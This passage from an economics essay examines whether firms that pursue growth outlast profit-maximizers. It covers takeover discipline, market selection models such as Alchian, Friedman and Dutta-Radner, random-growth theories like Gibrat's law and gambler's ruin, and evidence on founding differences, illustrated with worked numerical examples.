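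Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. The tenfold rise in oil prices during the 1970s increased the companies' cash flow and reduced oil consumption. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the country's top 200 firms. The companies kept exploring, although analysts' estimates of the value of the oil found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought companies in businesses they did not understand. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon an office equipment maker, and he counted such purchases among the least successful of the decade.

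Jensen's remedy was for companies to borrow money and buy back shares, which would commit managers to paying out future cash. A company can cut its dividend, but lenders can take it to court if it stops paying interest. He argued that takeovers, or the threat of them, forced this change on the oil companies, and credited three large oil mergers with gains of more than $17 billion for shareholders. Rising share prices do not prove greater efficiency, but *Free Cash Flow and Stockholder Gains in Going Private Transactions* (1989) supported him with evidence from a wider group of companies. It covered 263 companies that buyers took off the stock market between 1980 and 1987, and found that companies with more undistributed cash were significantly more likely to go private.

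Too little debt can also keep a company alive too long. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) uses a theoretical model of declining industries to show that, without takeovers, the managers of companies with little debt always close them later than would be best for investors. Any study of exit would count such a company as a long-term survivor.

Large companies became less safe from takeover in the 1980s. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen puts the value of American deals at about $180 billion a year in 1985 and 1986. He counts 63 deals worth over $1 billion in those two years and only seven before 1980. In Britain, some studies found that larger companies were more likely than small ones to receive hostile bids (bids the target's management opposes).

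Hostile bids also provide the best evidence that takeovers discipline managers. Cosh and Guest, as reported in Cosh and Hughes's review, compared 65 hostile and 139 friendly British takeovers from 1985–96. Profitability at the hostile targets fell in the year before the bid and rose significantly after the merger. Profitability did not change significantly after friendly takeovers. But the buyer's shareholders generally lost money even in hostile takeovers, and hostile bids showed no advantage on some measures and in some periods.

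Private equity firms apply Jensen's remedy by buying companies mostly with borrowed money. In the buyouts Jensen described, top managers often received 15–20% of the shares, so they bore more of the cost of wasteful expansion. Cosh and Hughes were sceptical of claims that the private equity boom of the mid-2000s would produce better results than earlier waves, but in 2008 it was too early to tell.

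Activist investors need even less money. They buy a small stake and campaign for the company to sell divisions, cut costs or pay out more cash, so a company can't escape them just by being too big to buy. Managers sometimes break up a company themselves before an outsider does. The British group Whitbread, one of the 19 long-term survivors, kept its independence by agreeing in 2018 to sell its coffee chain Costa. According to *Corporate Darwinism*, it did this to fend off a bidder who planned to do the same.

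### Do firms that want growth grow more?

Almost all of this research measures growth, pay or takeovers, and very little measures what managers want. We cannot infer a company's aims from its growth rate. In the worked example, the manager who chose 6% growth was expanding the company at twice the best rate for his shareholders. But for an otherwise identical company with better opportunities, where the return on capital was 0.184 − 10*g*² instead of 0.15 − 10*g*², 6% would be the growth rate that maximized its value. The two companies would look the same in data on growth.

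Managers who want growth and managers who want profit also make the same decisions much of the time. In the example, any manager whose firm is growing at less than 3% would expand faster, whichever he wanted. Cleasby (1983), in *Economic theory and merger behaviour*, studied British consumer goods companies in the 1970s and rejected the view that growth and profit are opposing aims.

One way to avoid the problem is to study managers' goals directly. Gordon Donaldson's 1984 study of 12 large American companies, which Jensen cites, concluded that managers were trying to maximize the cash and credit at their disposal, not the value of the company. This fits the managerial theories well, but the sample is small, and the study does not show that the companies whose managers pursued this goal most strongly grew fastest.

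Small-business researchers have come closer to testing premise 2 by asking owners and managers about their ambitions and then measuring growth. In *Aspiring for, and Achieving Growth* (2003), Johan Wiklund and Dean Shepherd found that small firms whose managers wanted to expand did grow more. The link was stronger when managers had more education and experience, and in fast-changing markets. So ambition helped most where the firm also had the ability and opportunity to grow, as Penrose's theory would suggest.

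Growth may also cause ambition. An owner whose sales have doubled may start to want a bigger business, and a survey taken afterwards would make it look as if the ambition came first. To avoid this problem, Delmar and Wiklund (2008) measured motivation and growth several times. They found that motivation predicted later growth and that earlier growth affected motivation.

These studies support premise 2 for small firms. The people who run small firms usually own a large part of them, so they lose their own money if they expand too far. The results may not carry over to the managers of a listed company, who spend the shareholders' money.

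## The view that markets select for profit

Many economists think a manager's desire for a bigger company matters little in the long run, because the company has to earn enough to stay open. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition removes firms that do not maximize profit. If this is right, a firm can put growth ahead of profit only until a better-run rival takes its customers.

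### Alchian's test and Friedman's

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a manager who can't foresee the result of a decision can't simply maximize profit, because each option has a range of possible results. One new shop might make between £45,000 and £55,000 a year, and another might make anything from a loss of £20,000 to a profit of £140,000. Neither choice is the "maximum". Alchian therefore looked at which firms a market keeps, rather than at what their managers aim for, and concluded that it keeps those with "realized positive profits". A firm that covers its costs survives and a firm that keeps losing money disappears, whether its manager was clever, careless or lucky. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is jogging.

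He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look wise, although they chose the road by chance. If the petrol stations move to another road, different travellers get through, even though nobody has changed course. Similarly, a rise in wages can reduce the average amount of labour that firms in an industry use, even if every employer says in a survey that he did not adjust his workforce. Firms that already use less labour have lower costs, so more of them survive.

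Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs are still playing after a thousand years.

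Alchian's account also allows for managers who think. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some innovate by accident because they copy badly. Imitation therefore plays the role that heredity plays in biological evolution. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that this part of the account was underdeveloped. If a firm makes its profits by luck, its rivals can't learn how to repeat them, and where competition is weak they are under little pressure to try.

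Milton Friedman's version, from a 1953 essay, is stronger. He argued that a firm will prosper and gain "resources with which to expand" if it happens to act as a well-informed profit-maximizer would. Any other firm will tend to lose resources and can last only if outsiders keep adding money. He concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximized profit, even though few managers make the necessary calculations.

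In the Marris example, the manager grows his company faster than is best for the shareholders, but it still earns more than investors require. The company easily passes Alchian's test, but it is not maximizing profit, so on Friedman's view the market should eventually replace it. Despite this difference between Alchian and Friedman, both sides of the later debate have claimed that Alchian's article supports their view. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, evolutionary economists see it as a revival of their approach and mainstream economists see it as a defence of profit maximization.

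### Growth paid for out of profits

Friedman did not explain in detail how profitable firms replace the others. Winter worked on this in the 1960s and 1970s, and again with Richard Nelson in a 1982 book. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) summarizes their finding that profit-maximizing firms have the fastest-growing retained earnings (profits kept in the business) and eventually dominate the market.

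For example, two bakery companies might each start with £1 million of capital and reinvest all their profits. If one earns 10% a year on its capital and the other earns 6%, they will have £117 million and £18 million after 50 years, so the more profitable company will own 86% of their combined capital. But if the more profitable company paid half its profits to its owners, it would grow by only 5% a year and end up with about £11 million, less than its rival.

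So the result depends on firms reinvesting similar shares of their profits. Nelson and Winter's model also has fixed prices, so a firm can expand without lowering the price it receives. All firms in the model have access to the same technology, so a firm earns more only by making better decisions. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, add that the argument has problems even without uncertainty, because it needs either firms that can grow without becoming less efficient or an unlimited supply of firms of every type. If the best bakery company becomes inefficient beyond thirty shops, it will stop at thirty, and worse companies can survive by serving the remaining customers.

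Luo's own model gives a result close to Friedman's without any firm growth. One firm enters the industry in each period. Its costs, demand and output are set at random when it enters, and it never changes its output. It leaves when its losses have used up its past profits. Each new firm lowers the prices that the others can charge, which makes it harder to break even. Eventually, the only survivors are firms that have the lowest costs and the best market conditions and also happen to produce the most profitable output. This result requires each firm to be tiny compared with the market, entry to be cheap, and a long time to pass. Firms in the model also face no random setbacks after they enter, and they never pay their owners anything.

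Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2002) studied an economy with capital markets, in which firms can also grow with money from investors. According to Luo, selection there favours firms that maximize profit, but models that assume all firms maximize profit still predict the economy's long-run behaviour poorly. One likely reason is that prices change as firms grow. A bakery whose recipes use a lot of butter may be the most profitable while butter is cheap, but its expansion raises the price of butter, and a different bakery then becomes the most profitable.

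Capital markets can speed up selection, because a profitable firm can expand without saving up first. But they also loosen the link between profit and growth, because investors fund firms they expect to make profits, including some that have not made any yet. If the investors are wrong, an unprofitable firm can grow for years.

### Harming rivals

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's claim can fail when firms have market power, meaning that one firm's decisions affect the prices others can charge. A firm may then engage in what Schaffer calls "spiteful" behaviour, which lowers its own profits but lowers its rivals' profits more. This makes the firm less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but still more likely to survive than its rivals.

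For example, two bakeries are the only sellers of cakes in a town. Each cake costs £1 to make, and the price in pounds is 13 minus the number of cakes sold each week, in thousands. If each bakery sells 4,000 cakes a week, the price is £5 and each earns £16,000 before rent and wages. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. The first bakery then raises its output to 6,000, and the price falls to £3. It now earns £12,000 and its rival earns £8,000. If each pays £7,000 a week for rent and wages, the first bakery's margin of safety has fallen from £9,000 to £5,000 and its rival's from £9,000 to £1,000. A bad month is now more dangerous for both, but especially for the rival.

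In this example the spiteful bakery is also the one that expands, so in a market with few firms, a manager who wants growth for its own sake might outlast one who wants profit. However, a bakery that expects its rival to close might flood the market purely for profit, because it could raise its prices afterwards. The argument is also much weaker in a market with a thousand bakeries, where 2,000 extra cakes barely change the price.

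### Why a profit-maximizer eventually fails

Dutta and Radner's challenge to Friedman does not depend on market power. In their model, a firm has a stock of capital and earnings that vary randomly around an average. Its owner can withdraw money at any time, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected value of all future withdrawals, discounted at the market interest rate. They reject a definition based on earnings because an owner who maximized earnings would never withdraw anything, so nobody would gain from owning the firm.

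A pound left in the firm may save it from bankruptcy, so when capital is low the pound is worth more in the firm than paid out to the owner. This insurance value falls as capital builds up, until at some level, *b*, the pound is worth the same in either place. An owner who maximizes profit therefore withdraws only capital in excess of *b*.

With this policy the firm is certain to fail. Its capital never rises above *b*, so a long enough run of losses will always wipe it out. Each time capital returns to *b*, there is the same small chance of such a run before the next return, so over unlimited time one will occur. Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time to failure is finite, including for owners who can choose between safer and riskier projects and who become very cautious when capital is low.

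A firm that pays out a fixed amount each period, smaller than its average earnings, has no upper limit on its capital. The probability that it ever fails is

exp(−2*μy*/*σ*²)

where *μ* is its average earnings minus its payout, *y* is its starting capital and *σ*² is the variance of its earnings. With average earnings of 1 per period, a payout of 0.5, a variance of 1 and starting capital of 1, this is exp(−1), or about 37%. If the firm starts with capital of 3, the probability falls to 5%.

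Dutta and Radner's formulas give a *b* of about 3.6 and an expected life of about 537 periods for a profit-maximizer with the same earnings and starting capital and an interest rate of 5% per period. The table compares the two firms' chances of still being open.

| Periods | Profit-maximizer | Firm with a fixed payout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 64% |
| 100 | 74% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 63% |
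| 1,000 | 17% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 63% |

The profit-maximizer is safer for the first 200 periods, because it pays out nothing until its capital reaches 3.6, while the other firm pays out half of its average earnings from the start. If a period is a year, the theorem only starts to matter in this example after two centuries. With a variance of 4 instead of 1, the profit-maximizer's expected life drops to about 50 periods.

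The other firm's greater safety reduces its value to its owners. At the start, its future payouts are worth only 6.6, compared with 15.5 for the profit-maximizer. But the profit-maximizer could become much safer without going as far as the other firm's policy. If it doubled its limit on capital to 7.1, its payouts would be worth 13.3, a loss of 14%, and its expected life would rise from 537 periods to about 670,000. It would still be certain to fail eventually, but failure would be very rare.

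### Who would finance such a firm?

Dutta and Radner argue that investors can make profit maximization a condition of financing only when enough equally good firms compete for their money. If firms differ in quality, the best can earn more than investors require, and the entrepreneur decides what to do with the difference. One entrepreneur in their model gives investors the same payouts that a profit-maximizer would, but leaves his own share in the firm. His investors earn the market return, and the money he leaves in can carry the firm through losses that would have ruined a profit-maximizer.

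The result still holds when new firms enter. If ten profit-maximizers and one firm with a fixed payout open in every period, the number of profit-maximizers levels off at about 5,370, where closures match openings. The number of firms with a fixed payout keeps rising because 63% of them never fail, and they become the majority after about 8,500 periods.

Dutta and Radner cite a model by Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become most of the population, but the few remaining profit-maximizers come to hold most of the wealth. In the earlier example of selection by expansion, by contrast, growth-seekers were a small share of firms but had most of the activity.

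### Firms that save and firms that expand

Dutta and Radner's result favours firms that accumulate capital, which firms can do without expanding their operations. In the example, the firm with a fixed payout earns an average of 1 per period throughout its life. After 100 periods, the surviving firms have on average about 50 times their starting capital, all of it in the bank, and no more shops or bakers than when they opened. A study of these firms would therefore find very large growth if it measured size by assets, but none if it measured size by employees.

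Expansion can even make a firm less safe. An owner who cares only about survival picks the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, not the one with the highest average earnings. A bakery that has capital of 1 and pays nothing out has a 14% risk of ever failing if its average earnings are 1 and their variance is 1. If it switches to a larger business with average earnings of 2 and a variance of 4, the risk rises to 37%. An owner who wanted a bigger company would switch, and so might a profit-maximizer with plenty of capital, but an owner who wanted only to survive would not. However, firms in Dutta and Radner's model can invest their capital to grow, so an expanding firm can also last if it keeps its risks low.

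### Objections to the model

In the model, nobody rescues a firm that runs out of capital. But the profit-maximizer in the example is still a good business when it fails. With 3.6 in new capital it would be worth 20, so investors should let it close only if arranging the rescue cost more than 16 periods' average earnings. Dutta and Radner reply that rescue costs may rise each time, until closing the firm is cheaper. They also argue that investors often can't tell bad luck from bad management, so it can make sense to drop an entrepreneur after large enough losses. The second reply seems better. The first fits struggling firms, but the firm in the example could be rescued a great many times before the costs became too high.

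If everyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, no investor would accept less than the maximum return, and Friedman would be right. But Dutta and Radner show that any delay in copying, however short, restores their result.

Takeovers are a more serious omission for large companies. A company with 50 times the capital it needs is the kind of target Jensen had in mind when he wrote about free cash flow. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover could limit hoarding, but expect some to remain if takeovers are costly.

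Dutta and Radner disagree with Nelson and Winter partly over the meaning of "profit", which Nelson and Winter use for earnings. An owner who maximized earnings in Dutta and Radner's model would take no money out, and the firm would have a good chance of surviving forever. So the two results do not contradict each other. In both, selection favours firms that keep their money, but only Dutta and Radner treat payouts to the owners as the firm's purpose.

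### An experiment on survival and profit

Dutta and Radner's result requires that some people run firms for something other than profit. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar situation. Each participant controlled a cash account that moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up than down. Before each period, the participant set a limit on the account and then received any cash above it. If the account ran out of cash, the participant was bankrupt for the rest of the period. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash left in the account was lost. Participants played dozens of periods, and their pay depended only on the cash they had received.

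Participants moved quickly towards the most profitable limit when it also gave the account a good chance of survival. When profit and survival conflicted, they kept setting the limit too high and so earned less. Oprea varied the feedback, the numbers and the wording of the task, but participants continued to hoard.

Oprea's supplement to the paper (2014) shows that caution would have reduced hoarding, because cash in the account could be lost through losses or when the period ended, while withdrawn cash was safe. The most profitable limit was 7 points, and a moderately cautious participant facing the conflict should have chosen a limit between 2 and 6. An extremely cautious one should have chosen zero, which meant taking the starting cash and going bankrupt at once. The typical participant could have earned more, and more steadily, by lowering the limit. Oprea concludes that many people are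 biased towards survival, perhaps because they wrongly assume that an account that lasts longer will pay them more.

The same bias in the owners of real firms would produce the variety of behaviour that Dutta and Radner's argument depends on. It would also make firms last much longer, because even a modest increase in the limit on capital greatly extends a firm's expected life. But participants in the experiment couldn't use their cash to buy shops or hire staff, so those who wanted a bigger business couldn't build one.

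## The view that firm growth is mostly chance

Some economists think firms grow mostly by chance, much as Alchian's coin-tossing Parisians can keep playing for years without any skill. On this view, a firm that doubled in size last year was mostly lucky and is no more likely than its rivals to grow next year. That would count against premise 1, because selection requires lasting differences between firms and a firm's luck does not persist.

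### A random walk in size

Under Gibrat's law, a bakery company with 10 employees and one with 10,000 can both expect to grow by, say, 2% a year. To explain why a few firms become so much larger than the rest, Gibrat made two more assumptions, as Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behavior in economics*, explain. A firm's growth in one year has no bearing on its growth in the next, and firms do not affect each other. Each year, then,

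size this year = size last year × (1 + a random growth rate)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of a firm's size is the logarithm of its starting size plus a random number for each year. Log size therefore follows a random walk. A sum of many independent random numbers is roughly normally distributed, so log size is too, which makes size roughly lognormal. If yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of *σ*, log size after *t* years has a standard deviation of *σ*√*t*.

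Suppose many bakery companies start at the same size and *σ* is 20%. After 25 years the standard deviation of log size is 0.2 × √25 = 1, so a company two standard deviations above the median is *e*², or about 7.4, times the median size.

| Years | Standard deviation of log size | Size of a company two standard deviations up (median = 1) | Share of all activity in the largest 2.3% of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
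| 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 5% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 55 | 50% |

All the companies in this example are equally well run. But a journalist who interviewed the heads of the largest ones would hear about 25 years of strong growth and would probably form a theory about how they achieved it.

The lognormal shape fits some real data well, including two datasets cited by Amaral and colleagues, one of listed American manufacturers in 1993 and another of about 80,000 British companies. But a pure random walk also predicts growing inequality, with the variance of log size rising by the same amount every year. When Amaral and colleagues compared the sizes of listed American manufacturers in each year from 1974 to 1993, the spread hardly changed.

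Gibrat's model leaves out the opening and closing of firms. In the American data, new companies were on average only slightly smaller than existing ones, partly because some were divisions that a large company had split off. A company's chance of leaving the data hardly depended on its size. Chance growth therefore kept widening the range of sizes among existing companies, while new companies kept entering near the middle of that range.

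### From random growth to a power law

Most new firms are tiny, unlike newly listed companies. The economist Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that if small firms keep entering and existing firms grow at random in proportion to their size, the sizes of large firms follow a power law, so the share of firms above a given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles.

A lower bound on size has a similar effect. Suppose each firm has a 45% chance of growing by 22% in a year and a 55% chance of shrinking by 18%, so its expected growth is zero. A firm that grows once and shrinks once returns to its original size, so the possible sizes form a ladder in which each rung is 22% above the one below. When a firm on the bottom rung shrinks, it closes and a new firm opens in its place.

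The number of firms on each rung settles down when as many firms climb from one rung to the next as fall back. That requires

0.45 × firms on the lower rung = 0.55 × firms on the upper rung

so each rung holds 82% as many firms as the rung below it. A tenfold increase in size takes about 11.5 rungs, and 0.82 multiplied by itself 11.5 times is about 0.1. So about one firm in ten is at least ten times the minimum size, one in a hundred is at least a hundred times the minimum, and so on. Unlike Gibrat's lognormal distribution, this one stays the same from year to year, although individual firms keep moving up and down.

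In 2001 Robert Axtell found a pattern very close to this one in data on all tax-paying American firms. Earlier researchers had found lognormal sizes, but he pointed out that most of them had used samples with few small firms. The match is impressive for a model that leaves out skill, but it can't settle the question, because other processes can also produce very unequal sizes. Robert Lucas, for instance, suggested that firm sizes reflect how managerial talent is spread among the people who run firms.

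### Extreme years

Growth rates themselves tell us more about how the luck arrives. If a firm's growth in a year were the sum of many small pieces of good and bad luck, growth rates would follow a normal distribution. Amaral and colleagues found that the yearly growth rates of American manufacturers of similar size look more like a tent, with a sharp peak and straight sides, when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The formula for this shape is

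*p*(*r*) = exp(−√2 |*r* − *m*| / *σ*) / (√2 *σ*)

where *m* is the average growth rate. According to this formula, about one growth rate in 1,200 is more than five standard deviations from the average. In a normal distribution it would be about one in 1.7 million. The real tails were a little heavier still. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, put the chance that a listed American company's yearly sales rise or fall by a factor of more than 150 at one in a thousand.

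In a typical year most firms barely change in size, while a few grow or shrink sharply because they win a huge contract, buy a rival or lose their main customer. This rules out the simplest version of the chance view, in which random changes are all small, but growth could still be mostly chance. It also makes a firm's record harder to interpret, because a company that tripled in size over ten years may have had nine ordinary years and one extraordinary one. A single event is weak evidence of a lasting tendency to grow.

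### Why large firms are only somewhat steadier

Large firms have less extreme growth rates than small ones, which goes against the strict version of Gibrat's model, in which luck is the same at every size. Amaral and colleagues found that the standard deviation of growth rates falls in proportion to

size^(−*β*)

with *β* equal to 0.20 for sales, give or take 0.03, and 0.18 for employees. The pattern held from companies with sales of under $1,000 to companies with sales of over $100 billion.

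Volatility should fall somewhat with size, since a chain with many shops can make up for a bad year in one with a good year in another. If the shops were equal in size and their fortunes independent, *β* would be 0.5, and a chain 1,000 times as large as a single shop would be 3% as volatile. With a *β* of 0.2, it is 25% as volatile.

One explanation is that the parts of a firm rise and fall together, because they share a brand, a head office and a boss. Singh and Geoffrey Whittington suggested this in an early study of British companies. Another is that most large firms depend on a few of their parts. If the parts are independent and equally volatile, then

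volatility of the firm = volatility of one part × √(sum of the squared shares of the parts)

A bakery company with 100 equal shops is a tenth as volatile as a single shop. If one factory instead makes half of the company's sales and 99 shops share the other half, the company is half as volatile as the factory alone, and the 99 shops add little to its volatility.

Xavier Gabaix, and separately Matthieu Wyart and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, built models on this idea. Gabaix modelled countries made up of firms, but his model works equally well for firms made up of business units. If the sizes of the units follow a power law with an exponent of 1.25, the model gives exactly the observed *β* of 0.2. It also produces heavy tails when researchers pool all firms, because the pool mixes steady firms with erratic ones.

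Moran and colleagues, who include Bouchaud himself, tested these models on listed American companies and found three problems:

- Firms that are far more volatile than others of their size are too rare. In the models, each doubling of volatility should make such firms about 2.4 times rarer. In the data it makes them about 24 times rarer.
- The averages of volatility squared, cubed and raised to the fourth power should all fall with size at the same rate, with an exponent of about 0.2. The measured exponents were 0.39, 0.51 and 0.58.
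- If we divide a large firm's growth rates by its own usual volatility, the results should be close to normal, because they add up the fortunes of many units. About 90% of them do fit a normal distribution, but the extreme years remain, and they are no rarer among the largest firms.

Because of the third problem, we can't explain extreme years just by saying that some firms are more erratic than others, since steady firms have them too. Moran and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory understanding of what drives firm growth. This counts against these particular models of luck, but it isn't evidence that skill explains growth.

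### Fast growth seldom repeats

The chance view's most important prediction is about persistence, which is how well a firm's growth in one period predicts its growth in the next. Researchers usually measure persistence by autocorrelation, the correlation between a firm's growth rates in successive periods. Autocorrelation is positive if fast growers tend to keep growing fast, negative if they tend to fall back, and zero if firm size follows a random walk.

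In early studies, Singh and Whittington found positive autocorrelation in growth among British companies, while Bronwyn Hall found none among American ones. *Growth Paths and Survival Chances* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2011) summarizes later work, including a 2007 study by Alex Coad, as showing mild autocorrelation that is positive for larger firms and negative for smaller ones. In most cases, a firm's past growth predicted its future growth poorly.

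Regression to the mean is probably one reason for the negative autocorrelation in small firms' growth. A single £20,000 order raises sales by a third for one year at a bakery with £60,000 in annual sales, but by only about 0.03% at a company with £60 million.

Very fast growth is especially unlikely to continue. Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Daniel Halvarsson, who studied Swedish firms, described most high-growth firms as one-hit wonders. Other researchers estimate that 10–15% of firms with one episode of high growth have another. Whether that rate shows persistence depends on how common such episodes are. If one firm in ten had one in any given period, a tenth of the fast growers would repeat by luck alone, but if only one in thirty did, a repeat rate of 10–15% would be a sign of real persistence.

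Near-zero autocorrelation is also weaker evidence against premise 1 than it seems. In the earlier example of selection by expansion, growth-seeking firms grew by 8% a year and the others by 3%. Suppose each firm's growth also varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 30%. The autocorrelation across all the firms would be less than 0.01. A study of 2,000 firms has a margin of error of about 0.04, so it would almost certainly report that growth was random. Yet after 25 years, the typical surviving growth-seeker would be about 3.3 times as large as the typical other firm.

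So yearly data can rule out large, lasting differences in growth between firms, but not differences that are small compared with luck yet big enough for selection to work on over decades.

### Gambler's ruin

Luck can also explain which new firms survive. In the gambler's ruin model, founders are like optimistic gamblers with a limited stock of chips. Each year they win or lose at random, so learning doesn't help them. They leave the table when they run out of chips or no longer want to risk the ones they have left.

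Coad and colleagues defend this last assumption for real founders. Most people start only one or two businesses, so they get few chances to learn. The problems also keep changing, from making a first sale, to getting a customer to pay, to finding a first employee. Optimistic people also tend to blame others when things go wrong.

Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting new venture survival and growth*, give a formula for the model, which follows earlier work by the management researcher Daniel Levinthal. If log size is equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that a firm has closed by year *t* is

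2 × *N*(−*d* / (*σ*√*t*))

where *d* is the gap between the logarithm of the firm's starting size and that of the size at which it closes, and *N*(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *x*.

Yearly growth rates among the Barclays start-ups had a standard deviation of about 0.9 in the early years. The table uses this value for two kinds of firm, one starting at 4.5 times the size at which it would close and the other at 20 times.

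| Year | Hazard for the smaller start-up | Hazard for the larger start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 13% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% |

The hazard starts low, because even an unlucky firm takes time to use up its starting resources. It then rises to a peak and falls again, because most firms still open have had good luck and are no longer close to running out. The hazard of the real Barclays start-ups followed the same pattern, and it too peaked later for those that started larger.

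Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2013), in *Growth paths and survival chances*, tested the model by following 6,247 British start-ups that began trading in the same quarter of 2004 for six years. In the 2011 working-paper version, they took the 2,184 firms still open after five years and recorded whether each firm's sales growth was above ("up") or below ("down") the median in each of the four years in which growth could be measured. This gives 16 possible paths. If growth were like tossing a coin, each path would contain 6.25% of the firms.

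| Path | Share of firms | Closed in the sixth year |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up, up | 7.2% | 6% |
| Down, down, up, up | 6.0% | 9% |
| Down, down, down, down | 6.4% | 23% |
| Up, up, down, down | 5.9% | 26% |
| Up, down, down, down | 6.6% | 33% |

All 16 shares lay between about 5% and 8%. The working paper describes every one as significantly different from 6.25%, the average share coin tossing would produce, but its margin of error is too narrow. For 2,184 firms, the margin should be about one percentage point either way, and only two paths fall outside it. Taken together, the shares still differ somewhat more than coin tossing would usually produce. But when Coad and colleagues left out the firms closest to the median each year, the ranking of the paths changed almost completely, so there was no stable pattern to explain.

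Survival was much more predictable than growth. Firms that had recently done well were far less likely to close, as the model predicts, because past growth adds to a firm's chips. But in the pure model only the current number of chips matters, so two firms of the same size should be equally likely to survive whatever their history. Coad and colleagues found that a firm that had grown to a given size was more likely to survive than one that had shrunk to it. They suggest that the owner of the shrinking firm is disappointed and gives up sooner. Sales may also be a poor measure of a firm's chips, and the growing firm may have had more money.

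In their later study of 6,579 start-ups over ten years, survival became easier to predict as firms aged, while growth became harder. Signs of financial trouble, such as unauthorized overdrafts, accounted for most of the differences in growth they could predict. Without the bank account data, they could explain only 3–7% of the differences in growth between firms.

Most businesses in the sample are very small, and the up-or-down method ignores how much each firm grew. But *A replication study on growth paths of young firms* (Werner, Wolter and Schneck, 2021) also found erratic growth paths in tax data on 895,459 young German firms.

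### Is it luck or ignorance?

Firm growth may look random because we can't measure its causes, just as a coin toss looks random because we can't measure the force of the thumb. Derbyshire and Garnsey (2014), in *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*, argue that the apparent randomness can come from researchers' methods, and they object to treating entrepreneurs as gamblers.

Most researchers use linear regression, which assumes that each factor has the same effect in every firm unless they specify otherwise. In *Is firm growth random?*, van Witteloostuijn and Kolkman (2019) compared it with random forests, a machine-learning method that can find combinations of factors without researchers specifying them. Linear regression explained 5–6% of the variation in growth and random forests explained 16–23%, using the same basic information about each firm. Even with random forests, more than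 three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

Even if nobody can predict growth, managers' decisions may still matter. Coad and colleagues point out that competition may be so fierce that most firms are about equally good, in which case getting ahead depends on luck. A firm that stopped trying would soon fall behind, but we would rarely see such a firm. This matters for premise 1 because, if all firms share a strong desire to grow, that desire could be essential to their growth without explaining any differences in it.

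### Differences present at founding

The best evidence against the chance view comes from following firms for longer. *The Nature of Firm Growth* (Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley, 2021) used official records on nearly all American employers since the late 1970s to estimate how much of a firm's later size was already determined when it opened.

Their method relies on how closely a firm's size at one age is related to its size at a later age. In a pure random walk, the effects of luck never fade, so the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) between starting size and later size never falls. If those effects faded and all firms were heading for the same long-run size, the covariance would fall towards zero. In the American data it falls at first and then levels off, as we would expect if the effects of luck fade but each firm has its own long-run size. The correlation between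 a firm's size in its first year and its size at age 10 is 0.55, and at age 19 it is still 0.44.

Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk (2019), in *The Nature of Firm Growth*, a draft of the same paper, estimate a model that includes both lasting differences between firms and luck. Differences present at founding account for about 85% of the variance in log size among firms in their first year, about 40% at age 20, and about 35% among very old firms. Luck accounts for the rest. Versions of the model that left out either factor did not fit the data.

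These results reject a pure random walk, but in one respect only narrowly. The estimated effect of a typical lasting piece of luck halves in about 18 years, which is almost impossible to tell from a random walk over the four years of growth that Coad and colleagues studied. The two groups also measured different things. Pugsley and colleagues explain how large firms are, while Coad and colleagues tried to explain how fast they grow from year to year. A bakery that opens with 50 employees may well still be larger 20 years later than one that started smaller, even if neither grew predictably in between.

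The founding differences are also inferred from the pattern of firm sizes, so the estimates do not show what those differences are, such as ambition, a better product, richer founders or a good location. Pugsley and colleagues removed differences between industries and between founding years before making their estimates, so the founding differences do not just reflect, for example, supermarkets being larger than hairdressers. They also cite a survey by Erik Hurst and Pugsley in which many people starting a business did not expect it to become large, so ambition is probably part of the explanation.

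Even so, the growth-seeking argument depends on a stronger kind of difference than this. In the example economy, growth-seekers grew five percentage points faster than other firms for a century. In the model that Pugsley and colleagues estimate, each firm moves toward its own long-run size and then stays near it, apart from luck. The slower part of this adjustment halves about every four years, so founding differences mostly affect growth in a firm's first decade. Selection by expansion would favour ambitious founders while their firms were young, but their share of activity would keep rising after that only if they opened more firms or their firms survived longer.

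## The view that efficient firms both grow and survive

Many economists think the differences between firms at founding that Pugsley and colleagues estimate are mainly differences in efficiency, meaning how cheaply a firm can make what it sells. An efficient firm can profitably sell more, so it grows larger, and it can cover its costs in a bad year, so it survives longer. If these economists are right, large firms outlive small ones because efficiency causes both size and survival, and a firm that grew without becoming more efficient would be no safer.

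The difficulty is to explain why inefficient firms open at all, and why some stay open for years.

### Learning from results
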